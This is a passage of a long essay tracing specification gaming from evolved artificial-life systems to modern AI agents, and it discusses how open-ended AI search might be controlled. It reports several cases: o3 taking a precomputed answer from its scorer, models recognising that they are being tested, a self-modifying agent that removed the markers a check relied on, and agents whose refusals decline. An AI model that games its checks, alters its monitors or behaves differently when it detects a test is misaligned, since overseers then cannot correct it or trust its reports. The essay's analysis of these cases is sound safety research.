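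The artifacts also offer a way around an objection from Hughes and colleagues, who argue that a language model by itself is not open-ended because it was trained on a fixed dataset that an observer could in principle learn too. They allow that its changing context might make it open-ended. In *TerraLingua* the models do not learn, so any lasting change has to build up in the artifacts.

A separate language model, the "AI Anthropologist", reads the records and classifies what happened. The study reports cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and families of artifacts that branched as agents revised them. It also traces differences between runs to particular innovations.

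The Anthropologist has one advantage over CLIP in ASAL. Its verdicts don't affect the world, so behaviour isn't selected merely for impressing it. But the agents and their judge both learned from human writing, which is full of laws, councils and founding documents. An agent that writes a constitution may be repeating what it learned in training, an objection Barrie and Törnberg raised about conventions among language models. A judge with similar training will readily recognise the constitution as government. One agent wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember," but a language model could have produced that line on the first day. To check whether culture accumulates, one could remove the dates from the artifacts and see whether people can tell late ones from early ones.

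In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six LLM agents on the internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. Each agent had long-term memory, tools and a monthly budget for its language model calls, and the researchers treated running out of money as death. They gave the agents no task. A language model assessed each agent's recent actions in words rather than with a numerical score, and the system used these assessments to revise a text file that guided the agent's behaviour.

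Early on, one agent woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose the name sami and rewrote the description of itself that it read on waking. When mass posting brought little response, the agents turned to writing that only they could produce. Masumori and colleagues also report that the agents became more different from one another, acted more often without being prompted and earned their first small income from outside.

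The researchers call this a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. People created the agents' accounts, repaired faults and added new components during the run, often because an agent had asked for them. The researchers had also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation, and the agents could find out that they were part of an artificial-life project. It is therefore hard to say how much of the new behaviour the agents would have developed by themselves.

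OpenLife avoids the problem of a small world by using one that people keep adding to. Channon excludes such systems from his list of self-contained ones because human activity already supplies endless novelty. An agent may keep finding new things to do on the internet mostly because people keep adding to it. Researchers could test this by giving identical agents a frozen copy of the web and measuring how soon they run out of new behaviour.

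## Evolved solutions the designers did not intend

Researchers who want open-ended evolution have trouble getting anything new, while those who evolve a population towards a fixed score sometimes find that it rises through behaviour nobody wanted. Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher at the company Thinking Machines, met the second problem in the early 1990s while evolving simulated creatures to swim, walk, jump and follow a light.

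Earlier projects had evolved controllers for bodies that a person had designed, but Sims evolved the body and its controller together. A creature's genome was a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node described a rigid block, including its dimensions and the joint that attached it to its parent block. Each arrow specified the position, angle and size of a child block. The program built the creature by following the arrows from a starting node. An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar blocks, such as the segments of a leg, and two arrows to the same node produced a pair of matching limbs.

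Each node contained a smaller graph that described the block's part of the controller. This circuit read joint angles, contact and light, passed the readings through units that could add, compare or oscillate, and turned the results into forces at the joints. A creature with four copies of a flipper therefore had four copies of the circuit that moved it.

Sims typically used populations of 300 creatures. The program simulated each one for about ten seconds, kept the best-scoring fifth and replaced the rest with mutated and recombined offspring of the survivors. To guard against loopholes, he wrote the swimmers' score so that speed late in the test counted for more than speed at the start, and a single push would not be enough. Many of the results were what he had hoped for, including water snakes, paddlers with flippers and walkers that moved like inchworms.

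### Creatures that fell over

Sims scored walking by average speed over the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that his early runs produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A pole 20 metres high that topples without slipping moves its centre 10 metres sideways, so over ten seconds it averages one metre per second without bending a joint. Some creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before the test. The program switched off friction and all joint forces, waited until the centre of mass had stopped sinking, and then began to measure.

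Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims first used Euler's method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. The errors are small for slow movements but grow quickly for fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where Δt is the length of the step and ω is proportional to the number of bounces per second. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains about 1 per cent in energy over 100 steps. If it bounces ten times as fast, its energy grows 2.7-fold over the same number of steps. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the energy added by these errors drove them through the water at high speed. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

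Sims corrected these faults, and the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics. His web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes a video of outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating".

### Other cases from digital evolution

Researchers mostly passed on such stories by word of mouth, since a bug that spoils an experiment is rarely worth publishing. Lehman and colleagues asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They picked the most striking ones, so the collection is good evidence that these exploits occur in many kinds of system, but it doesn't show how often. The organisers' impression is that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for.

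Peter Krcah also evolved jumping creatures. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Scores improved nearly tenfold, but the new creatures were long, heavy-headed poles that kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot into the air. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have closed this loophole, because the head of a falling pole is near the ground when its foot is high.

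GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score was the difference between a program's output and the correct answers, which were stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and because the scoring program then had nothing to compare against, it gave every variant in the population a perfect score.

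In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft and pilot. He expected slow progress, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the space reserved for it in memory and came out as zero. The simulator therefore scored the landings as perfectly gentle, though they would have torn a real aircraft apart.

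A flaw in the order of the tests can have the same effect as a bug. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous. They changed the poisonous foods in every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer, but they always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved that ignored almost all their sensory input and did the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. Randomising the order solved the problem.

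The same process also produces surprises that researchers welcome. Cully and colleagues evolved many gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could switch to another if it was damaged. They classified the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that no gait would keep all six feet off the ground. A simulated robot did this by flipping over and walking on its elbows. This gait was useful in a study of damaged robots, though it would have been a nuisance in a study of how feet grip the ground. Whether an evolved solution is an exploit therefore depends on what people wanted, which the scoring program does not contain.

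### Ofria's test environment

In most of these cases a population found an easy way to score highly. Charles Ofria, who worked on Avida, had a case in which organisms survived by scoring badly. He was studying how digital organisms evolve under high mutation rates, and wanted to see whether they became more robust, meaning less likely to be harmed by a mutation. Avida's rewarded tasks also let organisms evolve faster replication, so to study robustness alone he tried to stop replication from speeding up:

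1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and put the mutant in a separate test environment.
2. There it measured how fast the mutant copied itself.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria had planned, and then began to rise. He eventually noticed that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They appeared not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them, and they replicated faster than their parents in the main population.

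The organisms did not need to understand the test to evolve this. A mutation that made an organism halt on a few numbers would do it little harm in the main population, where those numbers were rare. But it would make the organism's descendants look sterile in the test, so the test would miss any later mutation that made them faster. Ofria's rule had only an upper limit, so a mutant that scored zero passed. He might have noticed sooner if the system had also reported organisms that never replicated in the test but left many offspring outside it.

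Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the main population, so the organisms could no longer detect the test. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms had evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time, at random. A mutant that performs a task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p and afterwards benefits in proportion to p. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Matching the test to real conditions stops organisms from detecting it, but one short test can still miss occasional behaviour.

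The solution that worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent and remove, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors, so that a single lucky result no longer protected an organism or its descendants.

Similar behaviour appeared in the 2026 experiments with programs for the Z80 processor, some of which stopped early when a register showed that they were being tested. The two systems differ in language, task and scoring, but in both, a test determined which programs got copied, and the programs received a signal that happened to be different during the test.

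### Selection on the measure

AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets the literal measure of success but misses what the designer wanted. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses the narrower and older term reward hacking for evolved systems that maximise a badly specified fitness function in an undesirable way. One of his examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for every mess it clears up, so it makes new messes. He distinguishes this from negative side effects, where the system reaches its goal but does damage on the way, like a robot that breaks a vase while crossing the room.

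The mechanism is simple. Selection copies whatever scores well, and the designer's intention has no influence except through the score. Suppose that a candidate's score is S = V + E, where V is its real value to the designer and E is the error in the measure. If V and E vary independently and follow bell curves, a candidate whose score is s above average has an expected real value of

s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

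above average, where σ_V and σ_E are the spreads of V and E. If the errors are spread twice as widely as the real values, only a fifth of a winner's lead is real. Evolution then makes things worse than a single round of selection would. An error that depends on a candidate's genes passes to its offspring, and further mutations can enlarge it.

Bugs also produce errors far larger than a bell curve would predict. When a team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game *Q\*bert*, one player triggered a bug that kept adding points after it had finished the first level. This raised the highest score by any program from about 24,000 to nearly a million, a bigger gain than any ordinary improvement in play could produce.

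An exploit is also often easier to find, since falling over takes less machinery than walking. But selection will favour the intended behaviour if it scores higher and small steps lead to it, as happened for Sims once he had corrected his simulator.

Designers can usually fix a loophole once they see it, but the fix may expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' model gave a very low energy to a solution in which all the atoms sat at the same point. They corrected the model, but the next solution broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration. They could see that these answers were absurd, but an exploit that looks like a good answer may go unnoticed.

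### When evolution writes the reward

In all these experiments, a person defined the score. Animals' internal rewards and punishments, such as the taste of sugar and pain, evolved. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an innate way of judging how its actions affect its reproductive success, and that this motivation system has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

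David Ackley and Michael Littman had simulated such a system in 1991. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the two neural networks that controlled each agent. The evaluation network took in what the agent could sense and produced a number rating its situation. The action network chose which way to move. After every move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one. Learning made that move more likely in similar circumstances if the evaluation had risen, and less likely if it had fallen.

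In Ackley and Littman's simulation, each agent inherited an evaluation network and an action network, with mutations. Learning changed the action network, but the evaluation network stayed fixed for life, so it worked as a set of inborn goals. Ackley and Littman wrote no fitness function. Agents with enough energy reproduced, and starving or injured ones died.

One experiment compared five kinds of agents: those that both learned and evolved, those that only learned, those that only evolved, those whose random networks never changed, and those that walked at random. It measured roughly how long each population survived. Populations that both learned and evolved survived longest, those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

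Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the original for giving no measures of variation, no statistical tests and too few settings for anyone to repeat it exactly. They rebuilt the world and ran each condition 4,000 times, stopping every trial after at most 2,000 steps:

| Condition | Mean survival of the population, in steps |
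|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The original order of the three main conditions held up. Evolution alone did worse than a random walk, and with 4,000 trials of each, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the 2,000-step limit gave evolution little time to work and cut short 479 of the trials with both learning and evolution, so the table probably understates what evolution can add. Populations with learning alone lasted nearly as long as the best, although selection had not shaped their agents' goals at all, so the experiment is weak evidence that well-evolved goals matter greatly for survival. The type of controller made a bigger difference. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations with both learning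 and evolution lasted 1,277 steps on average.

### Goals that drifted

The result most relevant to AI safety comes from a closer look at one of Ackley and Littman's long-lived populations. In its early generations, the genes that made being near food feel good varied little between agents, while the genes for the initial action network varied more. Agents had to learn to approach food, and a mutation in the genes for valuing it would have disrupted that learning. Later the pattern reversed. Agents approached food from birth, and the genes for valuing food had begun to vary.

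Ackley and Littman interpreted the change as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps organisms alive long enough for evolution to build the learned behaviour into their genes. Once the behaviour was inborn, selection did little to preserve the goal that had first produced it. An agent might approach food even though its evaluation network rated food as neutral or even bad. Its behaviour would look normal until learning had time to change it. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), their own account, attributes the population's long survival partly to the Baldwin effect and its eventual extinction partly to a related phenomenon they called shielding. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in this system or measured its strength.

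Evolved rewards can also differ from fitness without any drift. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherited reward functions and learned from them, and they had to maintain their energy to live longer and have more offspring. Sensible rewards for finding food evolved from random beginnings. The reward for movement split into two types, one of them largely positive, even though movement uses energy. Rewarding movement may still have helped, perhaps by leading agents to look for food. An evolved reward only has to produce behaviour that works in the environment where it evolved, so it need not match how each action affects fitness.

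Agents whose reward functions can change during their lifetimes may correct harmful rewards. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes simulated agents that abandoned a behaviour that harmed them, although their reward function had at first favoured it. The agents modified the reward function themselves as they learned. This ability would bring both benefits and risks in an AI system, because the system could revise useful goals as well as harmful ones.

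### How far the analogy with AI training goes

AI safety researchers worry that a system may behave well in training while pursuing a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple version with agents that learned to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the right and often ignored it.

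Ackley and Littman's agents are a fair model of one part of this problem. In their world, as in the coin game, the outer process acted on behaviour and not directly on goals. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour do equally well, so neither selection nor training favours the intended one. The experiment also shows that a goal can be right for many generations and then decay without any visible change in what the agents do.

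The comparison with language models also fails in other ways. Nobody was trying to instil a purpose in these agents, and survival was just a condition that their world imposed. Researchers could read each agent's goals directly from the weights of its separate evaluation network. Language models have no such labelled part, and it is still disputed how far it makes sense to say that they have goals. The agents kept learning from their evaluation networks throughout their lives, so a bad goal could gradually ruin good behaviour. Most language models in use have fixed weights, although their behaviour can still change in response to the text they are given.

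The cause of the mismatch also differs. The agents' goals drifted because random mutations accumulated when selection stopped removing them. Developers train neural networks mainly by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight in the direction that improves the score and does not add random mutations to parts of the network that have no effect. A mismatch in these networks is more likely to come from the training examples, as it did in the coin game, where running right always led to the coin during training.

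### Language models and their scorers

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes tests. This closely resembles GenProg's situation, and similar exploits have appeared. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, described a test in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, o3 returned the correct answer, which it had found already computed in the scoring program. When METR asked o3 whether the user wanted such a strategy, it answered no.

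Exploits like this make a model's ability hard to measure. METR reported in June 2026 that its result for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended on how it counted cheating. Suppose, for example, that a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and 62.5 per cent if the tester leaves out the 20 tasks it cheated on. None of these figures reliably measures the model's true ability, because it might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly without the exploit.

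Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated, and that this awareness made them less likely to break rules covertly. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, as it was in Avida.

Language models recognise tests differently, though. Ofria's organisms evolved under one repeated test, and their halting response would have been useless in a test with different inputs until a new response evolved. A language model has been trained on descriptions of many tests, and it can identify an unfamiliar one because the situation looks artificial. Randomising the inputs partly worked for Ofria, but it is less effective against a model that can detect an implausible story. His last remedy carries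 over better, since developers can monitor what a model does in ordinary use rather than in a staged situation. But a model in use may do harm before anyone reacts, whereas Ofria could delete an organism as soon as it broke his rule.

The older experiments gave good reason to expect that strong optimisation against an automatic score would expose mistakes in the scoring program, and that selecting survivors by a test would shape behaviour during that test. Nothing in them suggested that a system would be able to describe its own exploit as contrary to the user's wishes. The o3 case suggests that better knowledge of human intentions does not solve the problem by itself, because a model can represent what the user wants and still do something else that scores well. GenProg's results might have suggested otherwise, since its variants had no representation of what a programmer wanted.

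The older experiments also provide little evidence about damage outside the task. Lehman points out that evolutionary robotics usually takes place in bare simulated worlds, with walls, a few objects relevant to the task and nothing of value to break. GenProg was an exception, since its variants ran on a real computer and one of them deleted files.

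## Can open-ended search be kept safe?

When one of GenProg's variants deleted the correct answers, the researchers could tell something had gone wrong because they knew what they wanted. An open-ended search keeps generating new results without a final target, so its designers have less to compare each result with. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that creativity and control are therefore in tension in such systems. They compared the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives but doesn't design the products.

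### Creativity against control

Their argument comes down to three premises:

1. People run an open-ended search because they want results that nobody foresaw.
2. The designer influences those results only indirectly, by choosing the incentives and the starting conditions.
3. Nobody can write a rule in advance against a harm that nobody has thought of.

If all three are true, the designer can't guarantee at the start that the results will be safe, and a restriction tight enough to exclude unknown harms will probably exclude unknown benefits too. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find, including better weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and share with one another, and progress is slow.

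To explain why the designer's influence is so indirect, Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the designer's ideal objective, which includes not hurting anyone, from the explicit incentives written into the algorithm. The two nearly coincide when someone wants an accurate image classifier and rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentives are a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good. Biological evolution, for example, produced human intelligence by rewarding only survival and reproduction. If the search produces agents that can learn, they also have incentives of their own, just as people use birth control because their desires differ from what evolution rewards.

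Ecoffet and colleagues see an advantage in this last gap, because they think people got justice, creativity and much else of value by going beyond what evolution rewards. But people judge that outcome by human values, and a designer whose agents went beyond their incentives in the same way might not like what they turned to. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the prospects may be better if some ethical claims are objectively correct, since capable agents might then reason their way to them. Philosophers still disagree about this view, known as moral realism.

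A rule can exclude some harms that nobody has foreseen, provided that someone can check whether each result follows it. For example, a program that searches for mathematical proofs may find one that no mathematician would have thought of, but a proof checker will still reject it if a step is invalid.

General-purpose programs are harder to check. By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. A checker that never passes a dangerous program must therefore fail to pass some harmless ones, and these may include the ones the search was meant to find. For such programs, creativity and control conflict in principle, but the theorem doesn't determine how many good programs a cautious checker would lose.

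In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) infer that a safety check made today may not hold for what an open-ended system produces later, because Hughes and colleagues' definition requires that something harder to predict is always still to come. This is a good reason to repeat the check, but a result can be hard to predict without being harmful. A search for new knitting patterns, for example, could keep producing surprises indefinitely without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment with human values.

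They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. Its users shared more than 5,400 add-on skills, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in them. Releasing software quickly often leads to vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show that the trade-off is necessary. A faster safety checker would let a search run faster without making it less novel or less safe.

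### Proposed controls

Ecoffet and colleagues offered "few confident recommendations" and mostly proposed experiments. To measure how predictable a search is, researchers could run it for a while, save its state and continue it in several copies with different random numbers. If the copies produced similar results, the designers would have some hope of predicting the outcome from the conditions. Researchers could also train a controller that takes an exact description of a desired outcome and chooses the incentives most likely to produce it. This would test whether anyone can steer the search at all, though it leaves out the problem of describing what people want.

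Evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in about 30 generations, so people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to eat pests failed to control them and did great ecological damage. The fox breeders chose which animals reproduced in every generation, which nobody could do with the bees and toads once they were living in the wild.

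Human selection is also the remedy Lehman returned to most often in his 2019 paper on evolutionary computation. He doubted that a robot could learn without ever doing anything catastrophic unless humans oversaw it. The robot would need an accurate model of the world that identifies every catastrophe, labelled examples of all the possible causes of danger, or an overseer who stops it in time. People have to supply each of these. A safe robot can also have unsafe offspring, because mutation can make a safe controller unsafe.

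People soon tire of judging candidates one by one, so Lehman suggested training a model to predict their choices and having them judge only some of the candidates. But the model's prediction then serves as a score, and the search may find candidates that score highly but that a person would not choose.

Another approach is to keep the search away from dangerous areas. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark in which an algorithm must find good solutions for one list of niches without ever finding good solutions for a forbidden list. Sheth and colleagues suggested letting a search explore only within a small distance of behaviour known to be safe, and limiting how much more complex each result may be than the one before. Both limits depend on how researchers measure the difference. In Tierra, flipping one bit turned a self-copying program into the first step towards a parasite, so a small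 change in code can cause a large change in behaviour. If researchers measure distance in behaviour instead, they have to run the new program before they know whether it is safe.

Sheth and colleagues also want oversight that changes along with the system. Monitors that need little computation would screen every result and pass doubtful ones to more capable monitors or to people, and testers would probe the whole process for as long as it ran. They suggest that some overseers might be open-ended and evolve alongside the system. This would help with results unlike any that a fixed monitor had processed, but such an overseer would be unpredictable for the same reasons as the system and would itself need oversight. Ofria's experience with Avida favours a simpler design, since the remedy that worked for him was a fixed rule applied to how fast each line of descent actually replicated.

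Open-ended search may be more immediately useful for testing other systems, where its surprising results are the failures testers are looking for. Lehman pointed to an evolutionary algorithm that found many different images that a neural network confidently misclassified, and he suggested testing finished robot controllers on the obstacle courses that POET evolves. He left open whether the main research programmes in AI safety, which mostly assume a system that optimises an explicit objective, apply to AI that comes out of an open-ended process.

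### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2020 Ecoffet and colleagues had little direct evidence to go on. Researchers have since built agents that modify themselves. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Each of their agents consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agents edit only the code:

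1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked and existing offspring make it less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

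The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. These improvements carried over when Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

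The archive contributed to this. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored below its parent. A system that discarded every such version would have ended the lineage that led to this agent, much as Avida's population would not have evolved EQU if selection had immediately removed every harmful mutation.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents under strict time limits in a sandbox, a closed environment that limited what they could do to the host computer. They monitored changes to the code and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. However, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it had not, and made up the results, so the researchers gave the system a different goal of producing agents that no longer did this. They marked the records of real tool use and checked whether the model imitated the marks in its own text. The agents cheated when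 the system was given this goal.

After 150 rounds, one agent had reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached a perfect 2 after two modifications, but it had removed the marks it was told to leave alone. The check then had nothing to detect, and the underlying problem remained. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was not hidden.

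The case is good evidence for and against the archive as a control. Because the system stored every version, the researchers could find the exact edit that had defeated the check. But the archive did nothing to stop the edit, and since high scores make an agent more likely to become a parent, the cheating agent had an advantage over an honest one. Finding the edit also depended on someone looking for it. A perfect score after two modifications is suspicious, but a cheating agent that scored 1.7 might have passed for modest progress.

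### Misevolution

An agent can also become less safe just by getting better at ordinary work, even when nobody is testing its honesty. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in four parts of an agent: its language model, its memory of past tasks, the tools it makes or adopts, and its workflow, the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task.

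For memory, they let a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and write down strategies for later use. For workflow, they let another system spend 20 rounds searching for the arrangement of steps that solved the most programming exercises. Before and after, they asked both for harmful code. They then tried to repair the damage with an added instruction, telling the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to consider safety when combining answers:

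| Agent and measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions helped, but each restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

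The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three separate attempts at a task and then combined them or chose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to select the more detailed answer, and a refusal contains little detail. If each attempt refused independently with probability 0.363, and the last step took any answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did. This would happen with probability 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent they measured. This is only a rough check, because real attempts at the same request are not independent, but it suggests that a sensible way to improve programming scores could account for most of the decline in refusals.

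The memory results are harder to interpret because the agent's prompt was also longer after three rounds. Giving the agent the same amount of unrelated text instead would show how much of the drop came from what it had learned.

To test tool-making, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and led the agent to make a tool, and in the second, using that tool carelessly could be dangerous. Across eight language models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 56 per cent for the best model to 76 per cent for the worst. These figures have no earlier baseline, so they show that the agents make and reuse insecure tools but not that the agents became less safe.

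Language models trained on tasks they had generated also became less safe, in every case that Shao and colleagues tested. In two of these models, followed over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. An agent with a memory could change abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. Occasional testing might catch a gradual decline in time, but catching a sudden one would require testing the agent after nearly every change to its memory.

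None of these agents was strictly open-ended, since most were improving at tasks of a fixed kind. The results are therefore better evidence about self-modification than about the conflict between creativity and control. If anything, they suggest that safety can decline without much creativity.

### The case for open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues accept that open-ended AI is risky but argue that superhuman AI requires it. A superhuman AI must by definition do a wide range of things better than any person can. Human societies gain new abilities by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the ones that survive. Hughes and colleagues doubt that a model could learn to do this from a fixed dataset, because people seldom record how they arrived at a discovery. They conclude that the system will have to make and test discoveries for itself. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't show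 that anyone can build such a system safely. Someone who thinks this is impossible will take the argument as a reason not to build superhuman AI.

They also expect safety and usefulness to coincide to some extent. If people can no longer follow what a system produces, it is no longer learnable for them, so by Hughes and colleagues' definition it is no longer open-ended for human observers. Developers who want a useful system therefore have a reason to keep its results understandable. But learnability requires only that people's predictions keep improving. If their error falls from 100 to 99, they are still learning, but they may fail to anticipate a harmful result.

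Hughes and colleagues suggest having people guide the search, but they say it is "an open problem" how to direct an open-ended system without losing its open-endedness. Zhang and colleagues are more confident about their own system. They say the sandbox and the limited ability of current models kept it within safe limits, and they count the archive and the narrow range of permitted changes among its safeguards.

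The evidence for such controls comes from small, closed settings. The fox breeders chose every parent, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs produced only 80 agents each, few enough for people to inspect any that looked odd. Two results count against relying on these controls. An agent defeated a check in such a setting, and Shao and colleagues could only partly restore the safety their agents had lost. Neither group tested a system that chooses its own goals, the kind that most worried Ecoffet and colleagues.

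Limits on the search also work only while developers keep them. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the outer process, which picks the parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept this process fixed to save computing time, not for safety, and they recommend letting future agents change it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on evolving optimisation algorithms, two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can already edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. This leaves little chance to test a new version before it acts.

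## Containing programs that copy themselves

When people can't test every new version of a program before it runs, they can still limit what it can reach. In 1990, two years after a program written by Robert Morris Jr. caused a network outbreak, Farmer and Belin wrote that "all responsible researchers" in artificial life kept their programs in specialised environments with no access to the computer's operating system. Their example was VENUS, the world in which Steen Rasmussen's mutating instructions competed. They gave no survey, so their claim is better evidence of what the field expected than of what everyone did.

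Thomas Ray's first plan for digital evolution was to let programs in real machine code mutate and compete for a computer's memory, according to Dibbell (1995) in *Viruses Are Good for You*. He dropped the plan because he might release the programs by accident, and built Tierra as a virtual machine instead. In his 1991 paper, Ray called the risk of accidental release the "most urgent" reason for using a virtual machine, since an evolving virus could be hard to eradicate while its code kept changing. Another reason was that a virtual machine would not become obsolete with the hardware.

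### Why Tierra's programs could not run elsewhere

A program in Tierra is a sequence of numbers, each from 0 to 31, in the computer's memory. The real processor executes the simulator, not these numbers. The simulator reads the next number, looks up what it means in Tierra and changes the simulated processor or memory accordingly. If no number means "open a file" or "send a message", no sequence of numbers can do either, however long the programs evolve.

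Tierra's ancestor would not have worked if someone had copied it to an ordinary PC of the time and run it directly. An Intel processor would have treated its instructions, which are values from 0 to 31, mostly as additions, subtractions and moves to or from temporary storage. None of these values is an ordinary jump on that processor, so the ancestor's copying loop would not have repeated. This incompatibility was a second barrier to escape, since Tierra's programs already had no way out.

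The first barrier holds only if the simulator has no fault that lets a program write outside its own memory. Karl Sims's creatures exploited errors in their simulated physics, so evolving programs might well find such a fault by chance. Using it to escape would be much harder. A program that overwrote part of the simulator would probably crash it and end the run. Selection also could not produce an escape step by step, because a program in Tierra gained nothing from being partly able to work elsewhere.

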